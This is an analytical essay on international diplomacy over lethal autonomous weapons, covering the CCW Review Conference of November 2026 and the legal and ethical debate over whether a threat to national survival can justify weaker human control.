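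Each voting option had a drawback for Ukraine. Voting in favour would have meant supporting a text about the dangers of weapons that Ukrainian companies are trying to build. Voting against would have put Ukraine beside Russia, Belarus and North Korea. Abstaining, as it did in 2024, might have prompted questions from European donors that had voted yes.

Ukraine has told the UN that weapons working without human intervention risk an AI arms race, while its officials at home call for more autonomy. A government can hold both views if it wants the technology for itself but fears an enemy that has more of it. In that case, Ukraine would have reason to support a ban only if Russia obeyed it.

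Ukraine's survival is under threat, yet it is not leading the opposition to new rules on autonomous weapons. This counts against the idea that such a threat makes states oppose them most strongly. But Ukraine may not need to lead, because Russia's resistance in Geneva also protects Ukraine's freedom to develop these weapons, without harming Ukraine diplomatically.

### South Korea's resolution and the declarations

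South Korea has been much more active than the others, but on the broader subject of military AI. It has sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on the subject with the Netherlands since 2024. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate calls for governments to unite around principles for "responsible use". He also mentions a Security Council debate on AI that South Korea convened that September, in which about 80 states and observers took part.

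The main addition in the 2025 resolution was three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. The Dutch delegate said the sponsors did not "presume a fixed endpoint" and wanted each state to move at its own pace. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. South Korea supported it even though its main ally, the United States, voted against it.

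The term "military AI" includes targeting software such as Lavender, which the talks on autonomous weapons do not cover. This may be another reason Israel voted against the resolution. However, governments can easily support talks that have no agreed goal. South Korea can take a leading role in them without accepting any limit on its own army, and its domestic AI law exempts defence.

Russia's delegate complained that the text promoted an "exclusively Western approach" and objected to its references to the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments backed a call to action there. Israel attended but did not sign, and Ukraine did not attend.

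South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in September 2024, where around 60 governments endorsed a "Blueprint for Action". The blueprint said that people remain responsible and accountable for the use of military AI and should stay involved in decisions about nuclear weapons. China took part but did not endorse it. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 governments signed the declaration. South Korea and Ukraine signed it, but the United States and China did not.

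The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit in 2023. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, including Israel, South Korea and Ukraine. They agree that senior officials should oversee the most consequential systems, armies should test them, and people should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding and does not require a person to approve each attack.

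The American declaration calls for armies to use AI carefully and in line with the law they already accept, so Israel could endorse it without changing its legal position. South Korea and Ukraine signed both the declaration and later REAIM documents, but this is weak evidence about how much control either army keeps over its weapons, because a Ukrainian commander could comply with all of these documents and still send out a drone to look for its own targets.

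Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, also voted against a 2025 General Assembly resolution that demanded human control over the systems that command them. The vote is limited evidence of Israel's views on automation, because the resolution also referred to eliminating nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States voted against it too, although all three say that people will keep control of their nuclear weapons.

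### Taiwan has no vote

Taiwan lost China's seat at the UN in 1971, when the General Assembly gave it to the government in Beijing. It can't vote on these resolutions, join the CCW or block a consensus there. Beijing, which claims to represent the island, abstained on the resolutions in the full Assembly in 2024 and 2025.

A new treaty would not bind Taiwan, but its government could pledge to follow the rules anyway, as it already applies export-control lists similar to those of agreements it can't join. The pledge would please some European partners, but it would limit Taiwan's drones while leaving China free to stay outside the treaty. Taiwan could instead promise to follow the rules only if China joined, though it would struggle to find out whether China's army was obeying them.

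### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members hold a review conference about every five years to decide what the treaty should cover next. The one that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 was the best chance so far for binding rules on autonomous weapons. In September, the expert group had agreed on a text defining the weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, sent a video message asking for a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

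The main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the week. If all 98 were CCW members, they made up about 77 per cent of the convention's 128 members. That share would have easily carried a vote in the General Assembly, but a single objection could block the proposal in the CCW.

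*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker. Russia held up the agenda on the first day, and most of the changes came in closed meetings during the last two days.

| Stage | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
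| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| About 3.30 a.m. on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The final change removed the words "prohibitions and restrictions", which Guterres had asked for, and the word "negotiate". Russia's chief delegate had reportedly said that Moscow had given him no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind.

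Løvold, who clearly wanted a treaty, calls the result non-committal and expects further delays. Some negotiators told reporters it was better than nothing, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Governments now have two years to propose rules, which may be binding or optional. A requirement to draft an instrument is slightly more than the previous decade of discussions produced. But making the instrument binding would require consensus at a later meeting, and Russia or the United States could block that too.

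Løvold attributes the weakening of the text to Russia and the United States. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says Israel also opposed binding rules. Both accounts can be true, because Israel could leave most of the resistance to two great powers. The outcome therefore does not show whether Israel would have been willing to annoy around 100 governments by blocking a protocol alone.

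Disputed wording earlier in the same talks nearly settled Israel's legal argument in its favour. By Thursday, the draft said the future agreement would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Codifying law means writing down rules that already apply, so if existing law does not require human control, as Israel maintains, an agreement that only codified that law would not require it either. Supporters of human control would have had to show that a new rule was necessary, and any opponent could have disagreed.

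South Korea, Poland, Finland and the Baltic states got much of what they had asked for a year earlier. The talks stay in the CCW, and nobody has decided in advance whether the result will be binding. But their 2025 statement referred to possible negotiations, so stronger final wording would also have satisfied them.

### What Israel would lose if others signed

CCW protocols bind only the states that accept them, so Israel could have let other states write one and stayed out, as it did with the landmine ban. Its opposition suggests that it expects a treaty to affect it even if it does not join.

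A treaty could affect Israel even if Israel did not join. European governments that joined might stop buying weapons the treaty prohibited, and Europe is still one of Israel's largest markets. Israel would also find it harder to argue that international law does not require human control once 100 states had accepted that requirement in writing. If enough armies followed the rule because they believed the law required it, it could eventually become customary law, which can bind states that never signed. A state can avoid being bound by objecting persistently while the rule is forming, and Israel's statements and votes would help show that it had done so.

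Campaigners may now look for a forum where no single state can block a treaty. Løvold concludes that governments serious about protecting people will have to act outside the CCW, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s. They could negotiate a treaty without Russia, the United States or Israel. But South Korea, Poland, Finland and the Baltic states have said that negotiations must stay in the CCW, and Taiwan could not formally join a UN treaty. Unless some of these governments change their minds, a treaty negotiated elsewhere would probably begin without most of the states that are automating their defences because they fear a neighbour.

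## Whether a threat to survival can justify weaker human control

No treaty sets a minimum level of human control over autonomous weapons, so a government that wants machines to choose targets has to justify this under the general law of war. Officials in threatened states often hint at the same justification, that their country's survival is at risk and it can't wait for a person to approve every shot.

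### The argument from survival

Spelled out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A state may do whatever its survival requires, as long as it stays within the law.
2. Some defences that a state needs in order to survive work only if machines choose the targets.
3. The state may therefore use those defences.

The condition in the first premise limits the conclusion to defences that are lawful anyway. A commander who sends a drone to attack anything that moves in a town can't use it to justify the attack. Some writers drop the condition and argue that a state may break the law if it would otherwise perish, which is a much stronger claim.

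Critics of the bigger claim dispute its first premise, arguing that the law binds every state however great the danger, or that leaders declare emergencies too easily to be trusted with an exception. The second premise fails wherever an operator has time to decide or another defence would work. A critic can also accept both premises and still reject a particular weapon, because a weapon can be militarily effective but unable to recognise people whom the law protects. Those who fear that wartime exceptions become permanent mostly object to keeping such weapons in use after the danger has passed.

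### Walzer's "supreme emergency"

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer made the best-known case for breaking the rules of war to survive. He argued that a community in a "supreme emergency" may do things that are normally forbidden, including attacking civilians. The danger must be imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, well beyond ordinary defeat. *Even Dirtier Hands in War* summarises the test slightly differently. The state must be the victim of aggression and close to military defeat, and defeat must threaten extreme and widespread violations of human rights.

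Walzer's main example is Britain after the fall of France in 1940. Bombers were almost its only means of striking Nazi Germany, and they could rarely hit anything smaller than a city. A British review in August 1941 found that only about a third of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. Walzer thought that bombing cities might have been justified while a Nazi victory seemed close, but that the leaders who ordered it were still guilty of a serious wrong.

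Winston Churchill had used the phrase "supreme emergency" earlier, in December 1939, when he wanted to lay mines in the waters of neutral Norway to cut off Germany's iron ore. "The letter of the law must not in supreme emergency obstruct" those who protect and enforce it, he wrote. The danger was much less pressing then, because France was undefeated and Britain did not face imminent invasion. If Churchill, who was right about the Nazis, could declare an emergency this early, less scrupulous leaders will do it more often.

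A state's enemies can also claim that a threat to their survival justifies weaker human control. In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, the philosopher Jeremy Waldron considers whether such an exception would have to be available to both sides. On the morning Russia invaded Ukraine, Vladimir Putin said that Western policy threatened the existence of the Russian state. Few people outside Russia believed him, but an exception that depends on a government's own judgement would cover Russia as well as Ukraine.

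In *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, Bellamy rejects the supreme emergency exception altogether. He argues that leaders always have morally better alternatives to attacking civilians, and that these are often better strategy too. It is hard to prove that such alternatives always exist, but leaders under pressure do tend to stop looking for them early.

Among the states that have automated their defences against a feared enemy, only Ukraine has clearly met Walzer's conditions. It met them when Russian columns approached Kyiv in early 2022, but it had few autonomous weapons at the time. Taiwan and Poland are buying equipment for a danger that may be years away, so they can't call it imminent. At most, Walzer's argument could justify preparing an automatic mode and keeping it off until an invasion began.

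Removing an approval step is a far smaller departure from the rules than bombing a city, as someone who favours autonomy could point out. But this also means that many autonomous defences are lawful without an emergency exception.

### One set of rules for both sides

International law separates the right to go to war (*jus ad bellum*) from the rules for fighting it (*jus in bello*, or international humanitarian law, IHL). A state that suffers an armed attack may fight in self-defence, but it must obey the same IHL rules as the aggressor. For example, a Ukrainian soldier defending a village and a Russian soldier attacking it have the same duty to spare its residents.

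Moussa (2008), in *Can jus ad bellum override jus in bello?*, gives several reasons to hold the victim of an invasion to the same rules as the invader, even though this may seem unfair. Civilians on both sides deserve protection, whichever government started the war. If the rules bound only the aggressor, neither side would be likely to obey them, because each would claim to be defending itself. Russia made this claim in 2022, citing the UN Charter's article on self-defence. Moussa also points out that governments already took military necessity into account when they wrote the rules, so an army can't plead necessity to escape them.

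Courts have long applied this principle. After the Second World War, American judges at Nuremberg tried German generals for killing hostages in the Balkans and ruled that armies must obey international law even if this means "the loss of a battle or even a war". The Lieber Institute's *Exceptions to the Separation Between the Jus ad Bellum* finds some exceptions to the separation, mostly in areas where humanitarian concerns are less acute.

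Thomas Wheatley, a US Army major who teaches law at West Point, disagrees in the Lieber Institute's *The Moral Disorder of Jus ad Bellum and Jus in Bello Purity* (2026). He starts from the older idea that a government holds its powers to protect its people. He reasons that it therefore has no authority to sign a treaty that would require the state's destruction, just as a person can't sign away the right to life. Wheatley concludes that a rule can't bind a defending state where obeying it would mean political death, though it still binds the aggressor. He would apply this test to each rule separately and says it does not license atrocities. He also argues that the Nuremberg judges were telling an aggressor, not its victims, to accept defeat.

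Wheatley is right that a law requiring a state to accept its own destruction would be hard to defend and that few governments would obey it. But he would let each state judge its own case during the war and answer for it later, which would be too late for civilians killed in the meantime. It is also difficult to find a real case in which sparing civilians would have destroyed a country.

Autonomous weapons rarely force a state to choose between survival and obeying the law. Israel is correct that international humanitarian law has no rule requiring a person to approve each shot. But according to an ICRC submission to the UN Secretary-General, the Geneva experts agreed in 2023 that control over these weapons "is needed to uphold compliance" with the law. The amount of control needed depends on the weapon and where it is used, so a state under rocket fire can automate its defences without breaking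 any rule.

### What the 1996 nuclear weapons opinion left open

Supporters of a survival exception can cite *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court. The General Assembly had asked the court in December 1994 whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The opinion is not binding, but governments and lawyers take it seriously.

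The judges found that using nuclear weapons would "generally" violate the law of war, but said they could not decide whether it would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", with "the very survival of a State" at stake. They split seven to seven on the paragraph containing both statements, and it passed on the casting vote of the court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui.

Supporters of a survival exception voted on both sides of the seven-to-seven tie. Three of the judges who voted against the paragraph thought it too permissive, while Judge Gilbert Guillaume voted against it because he wanted an explicit right to use nuclear weapons as a last resort. He reasoned that if the law gives no answer, states remain free to act. Judge Carl-August Fleischhauer, who voted for the paragraph, also thought last-resort use could be legal, but only within an "extremely narrow" margin.

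Bedjaoui, whose vote decided the matter, rejected that conclusion. He wrote that the court had only recorded a legal uncertainty, and that even extreme self-defence could not free a state from the basic norms of humanitarian law.

The rest of the ICJ's 1996 opinion supports him. The judges agreed unanimously that any use of nuclear weapons must comply with IHL. They also wrote that even force that is proportionate as self-defence must comply with it. They called its fundamental rules "intransgressible principles" that bind all states, whether or not they have signed the treaties. The court was also uncertain partly because powerful states had relied on nuclear deterrence for decades, and they have no such history with drones.

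The UN's International Law Commission closed some of the gap in 2001, when it published articles on when states are responsible for wrongful acts. In its commentary, which Moussa cites, the Commission explains that self-defence does not excuse violations of humanitarian law. Moussa also notes that no international body decides when a state's survival is at stake, and that the court never defined survival. It could mean the survival of a government, of the state's independence or of its population. Kuwait lost its independence to Iraq for seven months in 1990–91, but most of its population survived and its government returned.

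The judges who would not rule out nuclear weapons in 1996 probably would not rule out a drone that picks its own targets either, but their reason would be different. The drone's user can obey the ordinary law, for example by attacking a warship in open water without endangering any civilian. The 1996 opinion would not make it legal to attack a crowded harbour with the same drone if it could not tell a warship from a ferry.

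### Rockets, warships and people

The law makes some allowance for urgency. Armies must take *feasible* precautions, meaning those practical in the circumstances, and fewer checks are practical in three seconds than in 30 minutes. The allowance depends on time and information, not on how much the state has to lose. An Iron Dome officer at Sderot benefits from it even though rockets from Gaza don't threaten Israel's existence, but an officer with half an hour to study a target does not, even if the country faces annihilation.

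| Target | Time for a person to decide | Likely victims of a mistake | Strength of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming rocket | Often seconds | People under falling debris; aircrew misread as a missile | Strong |
| Radar or warship | Minutes or hours, unless the link fails | Civilians nearby; a crew that has given up | Moderate, within tight limits |
| Person at a border | Usually minutes | Farmers, migrants, defectors, surrendering soldiers | Weak |

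Both premises hold for the rocket, because stopping it protects lives and a system that waited for a careful human decision would often fire too late. In *Autonomous weapons and the right to self-defence*, Kleczkowska finds no legal grounds for excluding autonomous weapons from self-defence in advance. In her view, their legality generally depends on how people programmed the weapons and whether they activated them in the right circumstances. A battery that intercepts rockets can meet that test if its protected areas are well chosen.

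For a radar or a warship, the second premise holds only sometimes. An operator with a working video link can usually approve the strike, so a state needs the machine to choose the target only when jammers cut the link or the radar transmits too briefly for the operator to respond. Radars and warships are military by nature, which makes a mistake less likely. Earlier drafts of the Geneva text restricted autonomous weapons to such targets, but the draft report of July 2026 dropped this limit. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends restoring it.

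The CCW experts' draft of December 2025 also proposed limiting how long such weapons operate, over what area and how many attacks they make. The limit on attacks would matter most at sea. If Taiwan sent 20 drones against a landing ship and the third disabled it, the crew might be climbing into lifeboats when the fourth arrived, and software that recognised only the shape of the hull would attack again. A limit on strikes per ship would reduce this danger, though it might also let a damaged ship reach the beach.

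The argument is weakest for an autonomous gun that shoots people at a border. One person walking towards a fence doesn't threaten a state's survival, and an operator normally has time to look before the gun fires. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people would not risk serious violations of the laws of war. Such a weapon may fire on soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and the law forbids armies from fighting on the basis that they will leave no survivors.

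In peacetime the law is stricter still. Human rights law applies to a border guard facing a migrant, and it allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The ICRC fears that armies' anti-personnel weapons would spread to police and border forces, where automatic fire would probably break these rules. This concern is relevant to Finland and Poland, which both expect migrants at their eastern fences.

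The strongest argument for an automatic border gun is that a mass assault could overwhelm human operators. But a gun that can't recognise surrender would start killing legally protected people as soon as some of the attackers gave up. The state could instead use automatic weapons against the attackers' vehicles and drones, and keep enough soldiers nearby to deal with the people. That would cost more, but saving money is a weaker justification for reducing human control than survival is.

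### Whether autonomy could spare civilians

Another argument for autonomous weapons is that human soldiers make terrible mistakes and machines might make fewer. This argument doesn't depend on a threat to survival. Heller (2023), a legal scholar, argues that critics compare these weapons with an idealised human who sees accurately and reasons well, and that real soldiers in combat often fall short of this.

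The USS Vincennes is a good example for his side, because human approval did not prevent a fatal mistake. In July 1988 the crew of this American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Sailors had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computer system had recorded it climbing. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and stress seems to have affected how they read the data.

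But one human failure does not prove that a machine would have done better overall. Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003 after the system misclassified them. Existing autonomous weapons also operate in easier conditions than soldiers in a city, because most are used away from civilians and, according to the ICRC, people supervise almost all of them in real time. A low civilian death toll under those conditions is weak evidence of how the same software would perform in a village.

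More accurate strikes may not reduce total civilian deaths either. If an army makes 100 strikes that each kill two civilians on average, 200 civilians die. Software that halves the deaths per strike but lets the army make 300 strikes would raise the total to 300. Israel's wartime use of targeting software is a warning, because the army also loosened its limits on civilian deaths.

If an autonomous weapon proves safer for civilians than a soldier in the same conditions, countries that face no existential threat have as much reason to adopt it as those that do. Threatened countries may be the worst placed to determine whether the weapon is safer, because they have less time to test it.

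### Exceptions that outlast the danger

The ICRC warns that without new rules, patterns in how armies use autonomous weapons "may become difficult to reverse". Older wartime exceptions give this prediction some support.

British bombing of German cities continued long after Walzer's emergency had ended. By February 1945 Soviet troops were less than 100 kilometres from Berlin, and Britain was in no danger of defeat. British and American bombers still destroyed much of Dresden that month and killed up to 25,000 people. Most of the Germans killed in the bombing of German cities died after the worst danger to Britain had passed. By then Britain had a huge bomber force and commanders who believed in using it.

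Israel has kept a formal state of emergency in force since May 1948. Its parliament renews it for up to a year at a time, during both wars and quiet periods. The emergency mainly concerns domestic powers rather than weapons, but it shows that a legal deadline doesn't end an exception if renewal becomes routine.

Governments sometimes tighten limits on force after loosening them. In 1977, 32 years after the bombing of Dresden, a protocol to the Geneva Conventions banned armies from bombing a city as if it were a single target. The New York Times reported that Israel halved its limit on civilian deaths for strikes on low-ranking militants within weeks of first raising it. The new limit was still far looser than the one before the war.

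A software change is easier to reverse than a minefield, because an update can restore the human approval step on every drone the army still controls. The update can't reach drones that the enemy has captured, and it may not reach those that the army has sold. Soldiers who have trusted the automatic mode for years may also object to losing it. A government could reduce the risk of the mode becoming permanent by permitting it only under a condition that officers can measure, such as whether jamming is cutting the links in a given sector. That permission would be harder to renew out of habit than one based on a general declaration that the country is in danger.
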